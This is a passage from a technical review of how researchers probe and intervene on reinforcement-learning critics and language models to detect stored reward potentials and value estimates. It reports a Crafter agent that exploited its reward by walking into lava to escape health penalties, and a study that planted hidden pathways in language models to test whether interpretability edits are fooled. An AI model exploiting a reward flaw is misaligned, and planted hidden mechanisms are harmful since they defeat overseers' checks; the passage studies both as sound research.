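
An agent can represent reward without ever receiving it as an input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on a wide range of games in a simulated world. The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes and grouped similar activations into clusters. They then tested whether the cluster alone could predict a fact about the agent's situation, such as whether it was holding an object. They counted a fact as represented if the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate when the fact is true and the success rate when it is false,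 was at least 0.8.

By this standard, the agent represented whether it was in a rewarding state. Reward affected the agent only through training, so the network had to compute this from its observations and the goal it had been given. The part of the network that processed the goal also distinguished states missing one condition for reward from states missing several.

A designer might use the number of missing conditions as a potential, since it measures how far the agent is from its reward. But a network could also learn to represent this number because it is useful for the task, so finding something that resembles a potential would not show that a designer had put it there.

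Researchers have also looked for goals in agents that steer a mouse through a maze containing cheese, by training probes to read the cheese's location from each layer. In the middle and later layers, the probes did better on an agent trained to reach the cheese than on an untrained network or an agent trained to go to the top-right corner. When the maze also contained a red gem, which did not matter to the cheese-seeking agent, probes read the gem's location from that agent's later layers about as poorly as from an untrained network's.

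This fits the idea that the later layers keep the information the agent needs to choose its path. But an agent that avoided cheese would also need the cheese's location, so the probe could not distinguish seeking from avoiding. The method also failed for the agent whose goal was the top-right corner, because every network the researchers tested encoded that corner's location.

In another attempt, a researcher looked for the goal in the network's weights. The researcher trained an agent on one reward, continued its training on a second, and treated the change in weights as a possible record of the new goal. Subtracting that change from the original agent's weights might have made the agent avoid the second reward, but it showed no such tendency after some retraining to restore its abilities. The change in weights probably mixed the goal with everything else the agent had learned in the second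 stage. Comparing a shaped agent with an unshaped one would have the same problem, since shaping changes which states an agent visits.

### Changing what a critic sees

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a critic by changing one detail of its input at a time and recording its output, without reading its activations. Their PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where a player gathers materials and makes tools. The agent earned 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also gained 0.1 when its health rose and lost 0.1 when its health fell.

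For each test, Naderi and colleagues worked out how the altered scenes should rank if the critic had learned the rules of the game. A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so a scene with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe should be worth more than a scene with only one of them or neither. The critic ranked the scene with both highest in 95.61 per cent of 3,483 cases. It passed a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67 per cent of cases, and valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31 per cent.

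The critic's estimates also fell during an episode as fewer achievements remained. The agent had no memory, but the items it carried gave a rough record of its progress. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late scenes, the critic's estimates for both scenes were lower with the late inventory in 89.1 per cent of pairs.

These results concern V', the value of the reward the agent trained on, and that reward nearly included a potential. If we set Φ to 0.1 times the agent's health, the reward for a change in health is Φ(s') − Φ(s), though Naderi and colleagues do not describe it as shaping. Like the humanoid robot's shaping in the previous section, this reward leaves out the discount, so it equals an exact shaping term plus a small direct reward for good health. In a game that never ended, the exact shaping term would shift each state's value by −Φ(s).

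The tests could not have detected that shift in the critic's output, because they only compared scenes in which the agent had the same health. Naderi and colleagues did test whether nearby water added more value when the agent was weak and thirsty, and the critic passed in 82.25 per cent of cases. But they measured the benefit of water by comparing scenes with and without it at the same level of health, so −Φ(s) cancelled out of the difference.

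The health reward may explain why this agent ended 69.0 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava. Just before doing so, it was nearly always low on food, water or energy, and 57.2 per cent of the time it still had full health. Staying alive meant losing health, with a penalty of 0.1 each time, whereas dying in lava was not penalised. Under Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero when an episode ends, stepping into lava at the full health of 9 would have brought a penalty of 0.9. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped killing itself.

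### Predicting success in language models

Some language-model studies start from the feedback used in training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) fitted probes to the feedback signals implicit in models fine-tuned on human preferences, and recovered significant information about those preferences from the activations of only five layers. More recent studies mostly test whether probes can predict if a model will answer a question correctly.

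In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) set the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. They trained a small two-layer network to predict this chance from one layer's activations, using the same kind of step-by-step error that trains a critic.

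The probe was scored before the model had written any of its answer. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's inputs were then removed one by one, starting with those it weighted least, and its AUC hardly changed even when less than 1 per cent of them remained.

The predictions were only moderately good. Across four models and two sets of questions, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better on both sets. At the end of an answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

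Xu and colleagues next tested whether the model needed these activations. One layer at a time, they zeroed the 1 per cent most important to the probe and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They compared this with zeroing a random 1 per cent, the top 1 per cent from a probe trained to predict the next token, and the top 1 per cent according to Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network to remove. The unaltered model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems.

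| Layer | Value probe | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the activations in layer 2 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points. The damage therefore seemed to be specific to reasoning.

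Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They had not established whether a probe trained on different answers would pick out the same activations. The chosen activations might also overlap with the few that are unusually large in such models, and zeroing those could disrupt a model regardless of what information they carry. The drop to 48.2 per cent under Wanda, which takes activation size into account, suggests that this is a serious possibility.

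Xu and colleagues also looked for activations that track how expected success changes from one paragraph to the next. They estimated the value V at each paragraph break by having the model finish the answer many times, then trained a second probe to predict γV(s') − V(s), the discounted change in value from one break to the next. When they used this probe to choose among four continuations, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent over three models, against 66.1 per cent for choosing at random.

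This target has the same formula as a shaping term with Φ = V. Activations that track it could therefore represent either a change in expected success or a shaping reward based on it. This study used no shaping, so the first reading is the natural one, but both would be possible in a shaped model.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the scores of other answers to the same question, using the reward the model was training on. They subtracted the probe's prediction from each score, instead of the group average that GRPO subtracts. The probe's inputs were the model's activations on the question and on its own reasoning, together with a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token.

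Predicting an answer's baseline from its own activations would bias the training. The model therefore wrote two answers to each question, and the baseline for one was predicted from the activations of the other. Without this precaution, average accuracy in a mathematics test fell from 50.1 to 40.7 per cent.

In a test on one model, the probe's predictions correlated more closely with measured success rates, and had a smaller average error, than those of a separately trained critic the same size as the model. The model averaged 58.10 on 17 benchmarks when trained with the probe and no critic, compared with 56.75 when trained with a variant of GRPO. The model's activations therefore contained enough information about expected reward for a probe to do much of what a critic does.

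In both studies, success meant a correct answer and the reward included no potential, so V and V' were the same. If Choi and colleagues had used shaped scores, each label would have been lower by the question's potential, and the probe would have learned to predict V − Φ. Accurate predictions of V − Φ would not have shown whether the model represented V and Φ separately.

### The nearest experiment to a planted potential

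Allchin trained agents with a known potential and then probed their networks for the hidden state of the task. This is the closest work to the missing experiment, which would probe for the potential itself.

In the simplest of his tasks, a string of 0s and 1s grows one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols and chance supplies the rest. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the finished string contains an even number of 1s. It sees every symbol but must track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. In a harder task, the string is a binary number that must be divisible by 3, so the agent must track the remainder.

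Allchin knew the rules exactly, so he could calculate the best possible chance of success from every state, and he used this as the potential. He reports the margin by which each probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state. On the even-or-odd task, the margin was 0.30 with shaping, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 for PPO without it. A network trained directly to predict the state reached about 0.46. On the remainder task, the margin with shaping was 0.35, about the same as the best result for PPO without it.

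A probe for the potential would have had little to detect on the even-or-odd task, because the potential is 0.75 until the string is complete, whatever the count. With one symbol left, the agent has a 0.5 chance of controlling it. The agent is certain to succeed if it does, and succeeds half the time otherwise, so its best chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. One symbol earlier, every choice leads to a state with that value, so the potential is also 0.75 there and at every earlier step. It is therefore hard to see why shaping helped the agent track the count.

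On the remainder task, the potential varies with the remainder, but mostly near the end. With one symbol left, it is 0.75 for remainders of 0 and 1, and 0 for a remainder of 2. With four symbols left, the three potentials are about 0.70, 0.67 and 0.67.

Even there, a successful probe for the potential Φ would have been hard to interpret. Φ was the base value of the best policy, so in an agent that had learned to play well, finding Φ would have been the same as finding V.

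## How could a probe show that a network stores the potential separately?

A network stores the potential Φ separately if it holds two quantities, one tracking the base value V and one tracking Φ, and combines them into the shaped value V'. Training does not require this. Reading Φ from the network's activations would not be enough to show it, because a probe for Φ could also score high on a network that works differently.

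### What the training loss leaves open

A critic learns by reducing a loss, usually the squared difference between its output and a target built from the shaped rewards. In the corridor, one critic might compute the value of s2 as 0.9 − 0.3 and another might learn 0.6 directly. If their outputs match in every state, they have the same loss, because the loss depends only on V − Φ.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) generalizes this point. A network can be split into two stages, h, which turns an observation into activations, and c, which turns the activations into an output. The training data constrain only the combination c(h(x)). They determine a property of h only if that property is the same in every permitted pair of stages that gives the same outputs. Few properties meet this condition, because we can always add an activation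 q(x) to h that c doesn't use. The outputs stay the same, but a probe can now read q.

If q is Φ, the resulting critic stores the potential perfectly but never uses it. A critic with the right outputs may therefore not store Φ at all, store it and subtract it, or store it without using it.

The same difficulty appears in research on disentanglement, which tries to learn representations that give each underlying factor in the data its own part. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without labels or assumptions about the models and the data. There are infinitely many ways to mix any set of independent factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones but the distribution of the data stays the same. For example, rotating two independent, normally distributed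 factors with equal variance by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and normal, and no amount of data can distinguish the two pairs.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds each. They found that the seed and settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

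Later work has found assumptions that make the factors recoverable. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that factors can be recovered if each changes the observation in a direction at right angles to the others and all combinations of their values can occur. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise relies on how factors act on the data and needs minimal assumptions about their distribution.

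These results don't help with a critic's output. The loss depends on V and Φ only through the difference V − Φ, so raising V by 0.1 has the same effect on the loss as lowering Φ by 0.1. Their effects therefore lie along one line and can't be at right angles.

We therefore can't infer what the network stores from the loss alone, but other features of training might favour one arrangement. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examined this for two known factors, the composition and the geometry of groups of atoms. How separately the models stored them depended more on the training objective than on the symmetry built into the network.

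### What could favour separate storage

One reason to expect separation is that the critic may learn the potential before the base value. Suppose a new agent's policy never reaches the goal. Its base value V is zero everywhere, so its shaped value is exactly −Φ. A critic that learns accurately at this stage learns −Φ and has to add V later, when the agent starts to succeed.

The potential is also often easier to compute than the true value. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance to a goal depends on only two positions, whereas the true value depends on where the walls are. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others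 was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, gives the shares as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A simple potential might therefore have a large and lasting effect on a critic's representations. But these networks had to keep both features because they had a separate output for each, whereas a critic has only one output, so later training could replace −Φ with V − Φ throughout.

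Varying the strength of the shaping would create more direct pressure to store the potential separately. Suppose the reward is R + kF, where F is the shaping term and k is its strength. The shaped value is then V − kΦ, which for s2 is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 when k is 0, 1 or 2. If the critic receives k as an input and is accurate at every strength, its outputs for k = 0 and k = 1 differ by exactly Φ, so it can't have discarded the potential. If k changes during training but isn't an input, a critic with a separate Φ could adapt by changing how strongly it subtracts Φ, while one that stored only V' would have to relearn the value of every state.

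Even then, the network might not store Φ itself. It could store V and V' and compute (1 − k)V + kV', which also equals V − kΦ.

Training on many tasks might also help. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to judge which side of each of several lines a point was on, using noisy measurements of the point. They proved that a network that does this optimally must encode an estimate of the point's coordinates, if there are at least as many lines as coordinates and the lines' directions span the space. With suitable output units, a linear probe can read the coordinates, and with many more lines than coordinates, the directions that encode different coordinates in the network approach right angles to each other.

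When an agent learns several tasks with one shared potential Φ, we can treat the base values and Φ as the coordinates. Two tasks give two outputs, V₁ − Φ and V₂ − Φ, but three unknowns, V₁, V₂ and Φ. Each further task adds one output and one unknown, so there is always one output too few and the condition fails. Also training the agent on one of the tasks without shaping would supply the missing output. A shared Φ could still save computation if it is complicated and the base values are simple, because the network would compute it only once.

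Even when a network needs both quantities, it may mix them within each neuron. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) works out when separate neurons are more efficient, assuming that activations cannot be negative and that large activations are penalized.

Suppose that V and Φ each take only the values 1 and −1 after their averages are subtracted, and that all four combinations are equally common. A neuron that encodes V − Φ needs a constant of 2 added to avoid going negative, while separate neurons for V and Φ need constants of 1 each. The added penalty is the square of each constant, so it is 4 for the mixed neuron and 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate pair.

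The result depends mainly on which combinations of V and Φ occur, and much less on how often. V and Φ could agree in 95 per cent of states and separate neurons would still be more efficient, as long as high V sometimes occurs with low Φ and low V with high Φ. If V and Φ never disagree, the advantage disappears. Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks, but those networks had to output both quantities, whereas an ordinary shaped critic only has to output the difference.

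### Networks with a separate output for each reward

A designer can also build the separation in. The Hybrid Reward Architecture of van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) splits the reward into parts, gives each part its own output head, and has the agent act on the sum of the heads. In one test, an agent collected fruit on a 10 × 10 grid, with one head for each of the ten possible fruit locations. The comparison DQN used an identical network, including the ten heads, but its loss applied only to their combined output, so the loss did not assign heads to locations. The version with a loss for each head learned much better.

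Van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward can be split in infinitely many ways, so the designer has to choose the parts. Suppose one head is trained on the base reward R and another on the shaping term F. Under the conditions for V' = V − Φ, the shaping rewards from state s add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so the correct output of the F head is −Φ(s) for every action. In the original architecture, each head estimates the value of pursuing only its own reward, so the sum of the heads can favour the wrong action. This does not happen when the reward is split into R and F, because no behaviour can raise the total of F.

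*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses similar heads in actor-critic agents, where every head estimates rewards under the agent's actual policy. It also defines a head's influence as how much the critic's recommended change to an action would differ without that head. A head with the same value for every action has no influence, so an accurate head for F should have none.

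In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the heads for position, angle and velocity all learned from shaping rewards, and all kept a large influence during training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied too much on shaping. The form of the reward may explain why. In the copy of the game's code in plangym, a library of simulated environments, the shaping reward is the undiscounted change in a score, and on the last step a reward of 100 or −100 replaces it. The total therefore still includes the score just before the end, which the agent can change by acting differently. Grześ warned about this fault. Errors in the learned heads might also have contributed.

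Separate heads make it easy to vary a reward's strength, because the weights apply after each head makes its prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues gradually raised the weight of a penalty for falling from 0.01 to nearly 1 while training a simulated walker, which helped it make progress early on. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also combines separate value branches with weights that change during training.

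In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) gave one version of AlphaZero's network an extra head that learned to output the potential. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself and searching ahead, and the potential here scored Othello positions by features such as corners held and moves available. The head's training weight fell from 1 to 0.1. Another version added the change in potential to the values used during search. Only the combination consistently learned faster than ordinary AlphaZero.

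In every version, the value head learned from the unshaped result of the game, so it estimated V and the network did not have to subtract Φ. Because this network was trained to represent both V and Φ, we can't infer from it whether a critic trained only on shaped rewards would do the same. It would be useful for testing a probe, because we know what the probe should find.

### Why a successful probe proves little

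The potential is a function of the state, so a probe may find it in any network that keeps enough information about the state. Suppose a network has one unit for each cell of the corridor. A linear probe can give those units weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and read Φ perfectly, even if the network has never received a shaping reward. It could read any other potential just as well. This can happen even before training. In the untrained networks of Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, a linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

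A probe may also use V' as a stand-in for Φ. The corridor's shaped values are 0.81, 0.6 and 0.4, and its potentials are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula 1.463 × (0.81 − V') gives 0, 0.307 and 0.6, so a probe with access only to the critic's final output would recover the potential almost exactly.

In a larger task this may not work, but subtraction can give the same result. Suppose linear probes can read both V and V' from the activations h:

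V = a·h + a₀ and V' = b·h + b₀.

Here a and b are lists of weights, and a·h is the weighted sum of the activations. Then

Φ = V − V' = (a − b)·h + (a₀ − b₀).

This is also a linear probe, so it can recover Φ even if no part of the network computed it. If the probes for V and V' have independent errors of about 0.05, the error in Φ is about 0.07. For a potential with a standard deviation of 0.3, the probe would still account for 94 per cent of the variance.

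An accurate shaped critic has to encode V', and it may also encode V or enough about the state to work it out. If it does, we would expect a probe to score well on Φ even if the network doesn't store Φ separately. A poor score is more informative, because a probe should score well if the network stores Φ in a simple form. But a poor score doesn't rule out separate storage, since the network might store Φ in a form that a linear probe can't read.

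Another approach is to train the probe without choosing a value function as its label. The probe's output v should be consistent with the rewards, so we can minimise

[v(s) − (r + γv(s'))]²

over recorded steps from s to s'. The answer depends on which reward we use for r. With the base reward, a perfect fit returns V, and with the shaped reward it returns V'. If we used the shaping term alone, the same method would return −Φ. A good fit shows only that the activations contain enough information to compute the value of the reward we supplied.

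Supplying the reward might seem like cheating, but a condition that doesn't use it may not distinguish V from V'. For example, a good policy should be worth at least as much in each state as a copy of it with random mistakes added, so we could train a pair of probes to satisfy that ordering. V and V' satisfy this condition equally well, because shaping lowers both policies' values by Φ(s) and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

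### An experiment with matched agents

A better test would compare agents that differ only in their shaping. A suitable task is a maze with a few hundred cells, where the researchers can calculate V exactly. They would train four groups:

- agents with no shaping
- agents with a potential Φ₁ based on straight-line distance to the goal
- agents with a different sensible potential, Φ₂, such as one based on the number of rooms left to cross
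- agents with a random potential Φ₃, made by giving random numbers to a few scattered cells and filling in the rest smoothly

The random potential, Φ₃, matters because an unshaped agent may well represent distance anyway but would gain nothing by computing Φ₃. The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that shaping with even this potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

All groups should use the same learning algorithm, because a difference in how well a probe reads Φ could otherwise easily come from the algorithm. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained a DQN and a PPO agent on a maze, using networks that were identical except for the output heads. The DQN's activations were similar for cells that were equivalent by symmetry, while the PPO agent's were similar for cells with the same best action.

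Shaping also changes which cells an agent visits. The researchers could avoid this by first training only critics, all on the same recorded episodes from one fixed policy. V would then be the same function in every group. A second round could let the agents learn freely.

For every network, the researchers would fit linear probes for V and each potential on some regions of the maze and test them on others, because neighbouring cells have similar potentials. The main result would be how much better a probe predicts Φ₁ from networks shaped with Φ₁ than from the other groups, and likewise for Φ₂ and Φ₃. Each group needs several seeds, perhaps ten, since Locatello and colleagues found that the seed can matter more than the method. The gap between groups has to be large compared with the variation within them.

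The test cells must include some that V and Φ rank in different orders. Suppose Φ₁ is 0.5 minus 0.05 for each unit of straight-line distance, γ is 0.9, and the reward at the goal is 1.

| Cell | Steps to goal | Straight-line distance | V | Φ₁ | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Along an open corridor | 5 | 5 | 0.656 | 0.25 | 0.406 |
| Behind a thin wall | 12 | 1 | 0.314 | 0.45 | −0.136 |

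Researchers can detect a probe that reads V instead of Φ₁ by comparing the corridor cell with the cell behind the wall, because V is higher in the corridor and Φ₁ is higher behind the wall. This comparison can't detect a probe that reads V' with the sign reversed, because −V' is also higher behind the wall. To detect that, the researchers need to compare the cell beside the goal with the corridor cell, which Φ₁ and −V' rank in opposite orders.

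The experiment also needs a control task, the check with arbitrary labels described earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test probes that read parts of speech from a language model. They assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

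| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have memorised most of its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

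Control tasks have a weakness, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. If the activations identify each word, they also contain enough information to recover any random labelling of words.

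A random number for each maze cell would also be too easy a control to beat, because no probe could predict the numbers in a region it had not trained on. A fairer control is the distance to a randomly chosen cell, which varies as smoothly as Φ₁ but is unrelated to the reward.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used another control, shuffling the real labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe that had learned only the effect of position would do as well on the shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels, with average gains in AUC of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. In the maze, researchers could shuffle Φ₁ among cells with nearly equal V'. A probe that did just as well on the shuffled values would only have been reading V'.

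They could also remove V' directly by subtracting from both the activations and the labels whatever a linear function of V' can predict. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* removed composition this way before measuring geometry. In unshaped networks, they would remove V instead.

The table shows what each account of the critic predicts after this step. "Extra" means a probe reads the potential better from networks shaped with it than from the other groups.

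| What the shaped critic does | Distance potential Φ₁ | Random potential Φ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Stores only V' and ordinary facts about the state | No extra | No extra |
| Stores distance because it is useful for the task | Readable in all groups, little extra | No extra |
| Stores V and Φ and subtracts | Extra | Extra |
| Stores V alongside V' | Extra | Extra |
| Learned Φ early and no longer uses it | Extra | Extra |

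The experiment could rule out the first two accounts, but the last three predict the same result. Because V = V' + Φ, removing everything predictable from V' leaves the same remainder for V as for Φ. A probe therefore can't distinguish a network that stores V alongside V' from one that stores Φ.

Probing copies of the networks saved at intervals during training might offer some evidence about the last account, since a leftover from early training should fade as the agent improves. To find out whether the critic uses the information the probe detects, researchers would have to change the activations, which the next section covers.

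A null result would need a check too. The researchers could train some networks with an extra head for Φ₁, like Boeckx and Neyt's. If the probe found no extra trace of Φ₁ even in those networks, its failure on ordinary critics would be little evidence that they don't store Φ₁ separately.

### When the potential is close to the value

The experiment works only if V and Φ differ enough for the probe to tell them apart. Suppose Φ estimates V with errors of about 0.02, while the probe's errors are about 0.05. A probe trained to read V will then score about as well on Φ, and few test cells will rank differently under V and Φ by a margin the probe can detect. The shaped value V' will also be small, since it is the error in Φ with its sign reversed.

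When Φ = V, the probe's labels for the potential and the value are identical. The critic only has to output zero, so it doesn't need to represent either quantity, although a probe may still be able to read both from the information the network keeps about the state.

The test can fail well before that point. If Φ is half of V, then so is V', and a probe that reads any of the three can obtain the other two by rescaling. No choice of test cells will help, because all three rank every pair of cells in the same order. The potential that Adamczyk and colleagues built from the agent's own values has the same problem.

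Separate storage is also less advantageous when the potential is close to V. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, separate neurons help when V can be high while Φ is low and low while Φ is high, and those combinations disappear as Φ approaches V. The potentials that speed up learning most tend to be good guesses at V, so the experiment would work best with potentials that few designers would choose. A critic that stored the random potential separately might not store a useful one that way.

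## Can interventions or changed conditions tell the potential from the base reward?

A probe may read the potential Φ from a network that never uses it, so researchers have to change something and watch the effect. They can change the activations directly or change the agent's circumstances, for example by ending the shaping, altering the discount factor or rearranging the maze.

### Values that language models represent but often ignore

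In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues tested three language models on finding a goal on a 5 × 5 grid and on buying products on a simulated shopping site. On the grid, a model saw only the four neighbouring cells and a record of the cells it had already seen, and it had 24 steps to reach the goal. Before each move, a linear probe on the model's activations predicted how far from the goal each of the four moves would leave the model.

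The probe picked the best move in about 98 per cent of states or more, but in 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of states, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model chose a worse move. The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8 per cent. The weakest model reached the goal on only 12.64 per cent of maps. On the shopping site, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8 to 43.9 per cent of cases, against 8.3 to 12.7 per cent for the reverse.

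Luo and colleagues call the quantity "value", but on the grid it is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, counting unseen cells as free. Their baseline was a simpler distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no obstacles. Designers use both kinds of score as potentials, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's two maze potentials were very similar to these. The probe did well even where an obstacle forced a detour and the simpler distance favoured the wrong move. The models' activations therefore contained something like a good potential, although Luo and colleagues had not trained the models on the task. However, the models often failed to act on it.

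The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. They added the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe's reading favour the better move, but this had little effect on the models' choices at any layer. In another method, they compared the activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free, and learned how the activations changed along with the probe's readings. Adding changes of that kind shifted the models' choices more consistently, mainly in later layers, and raised the weakest model's success rate on 100 test maps from 14 to 30 per cent.

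A network can still use a quantity even if the simpler method fails. Suppose a network uses one unit that holds Φ plus the sum of nine unrelated signals, and nine other units each hold one of those signals. A probe can recover Φ by subtracting the nine units from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.1 to the first unit and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others, so the unit the network uses hardly changes. Comparing two situations that differ only in Φ would show a change only in the first unit, which may partly explain why the second method worked better.

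### Swapping potentials inside a critic

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a more exact test, the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that certain units hold the sum of the first two. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6. Then we repeat the first run with the suspected units' activations copied from the second. If we are right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network that got 88 per cent of the problems right partly matched the step-by-step logic they had proposed, while one that got 46 per cent right did not.

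The same test would suit a shaped critic. In the corridor, we would run the critic on s2, where Φ is 0.3, and copy the activations of the units we suspect of holding Φ into a run on s1. At s1, the base value is 0.81 and Φ is 0.

| What the copied units hold | Critic's output for s1 after the swap |
|---|---|
| Φ, which the critic subtracts from V | 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51 |
| V, from which the critic subtracts Φ | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
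| The finished value V' | 0.6 |
| Something the critic does not use | 0.81 |

This could show whether the critic subtracts a stored Φ, which the probes in the matched-agent experiment left open. If the critic learned Φ early and no longer uses it, copying Φ leaves the output at 0.81. If the critic holds V alongside V' without using it, copying V also leaves the output at 0.81. Only a critic that subtracts a stored Φ should output 0.51. One match could be luck, so we would also copy s3's potential into s1, which should give 0.21, and s1's potential into s3, which should give 1.

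Nobody appears to have published this test on a critic trained with a known potential. The inventory swaps by Naderi and colleagues come closest, but they changed the critic's input, which can't isolate a potential. If we lowered the player's health from 9 to 4 in the input, a potential of 0.1 times health would fall by 0.5, but V would also change, because a weaker player is less likely to survive long enough to earn more rewards.

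Researchers often don't know which units to copy, so they train a search to find a combination of activations whose swap gives the expected output. Such a search can succeed even if the critic never computed Φ. Suppose one unit holds V' and feeds the output, while another holds V and feeds nothing. Φ is the difference V − V', so an edit that raises it by 0.3 without changing the V unit must lower the V' unit from 0.81 to 0.51, and the output changes with it. The critic then passes the test. If we copied whole units instead, this critic would output 0.6 or 0.81 and correctly fail. But a critic that did subtract Φ would also fail if Φ were spread over many units.

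Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often searches go wrong in this way. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt tested, but editing the activations could turn them on. The researchers then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", three of the four kinds of pathway pushed units outside their normal range of activity. When a search was trained on models with these pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly through them.

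Two common measures of how far an edit takes the activations from any the network produces naturally did worse than chance at spotting the false successes in this task, so rejecting edits that score high on them is not a reliable safeguard. Liu and Chen had more success when they held each unit in later layers within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This check identified false successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range.

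False successes may be uncommon in networks that nobody has tampered with. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of search on one task.

The corridor swap is especially vulnerable to this problem because no state in the corridor combines a base value of 0.81 with a potential of 0.3. Training never required the critic to handle that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution, though this is sometimes harmless. In a larger maze, researchers could choose pairs of cells for which some third cell has the base value of one and the potential of the other. The edited critic's output should then match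 its ordinary output for the third cell. Even a high success rate would support the explanation only for the tested pairs, as *PLOT* (2026) points out about swap tests in general.

### Which edits can change behaviour

Even if a swap changes an agent's values as predicted, its behaviour may stay the same. Removing the potential from a shaped DQN's action values in s2 raises them from 0.6 and 0.429 to 0.9 and 0.729, but the agent still steps forward because the gap between them is the same.

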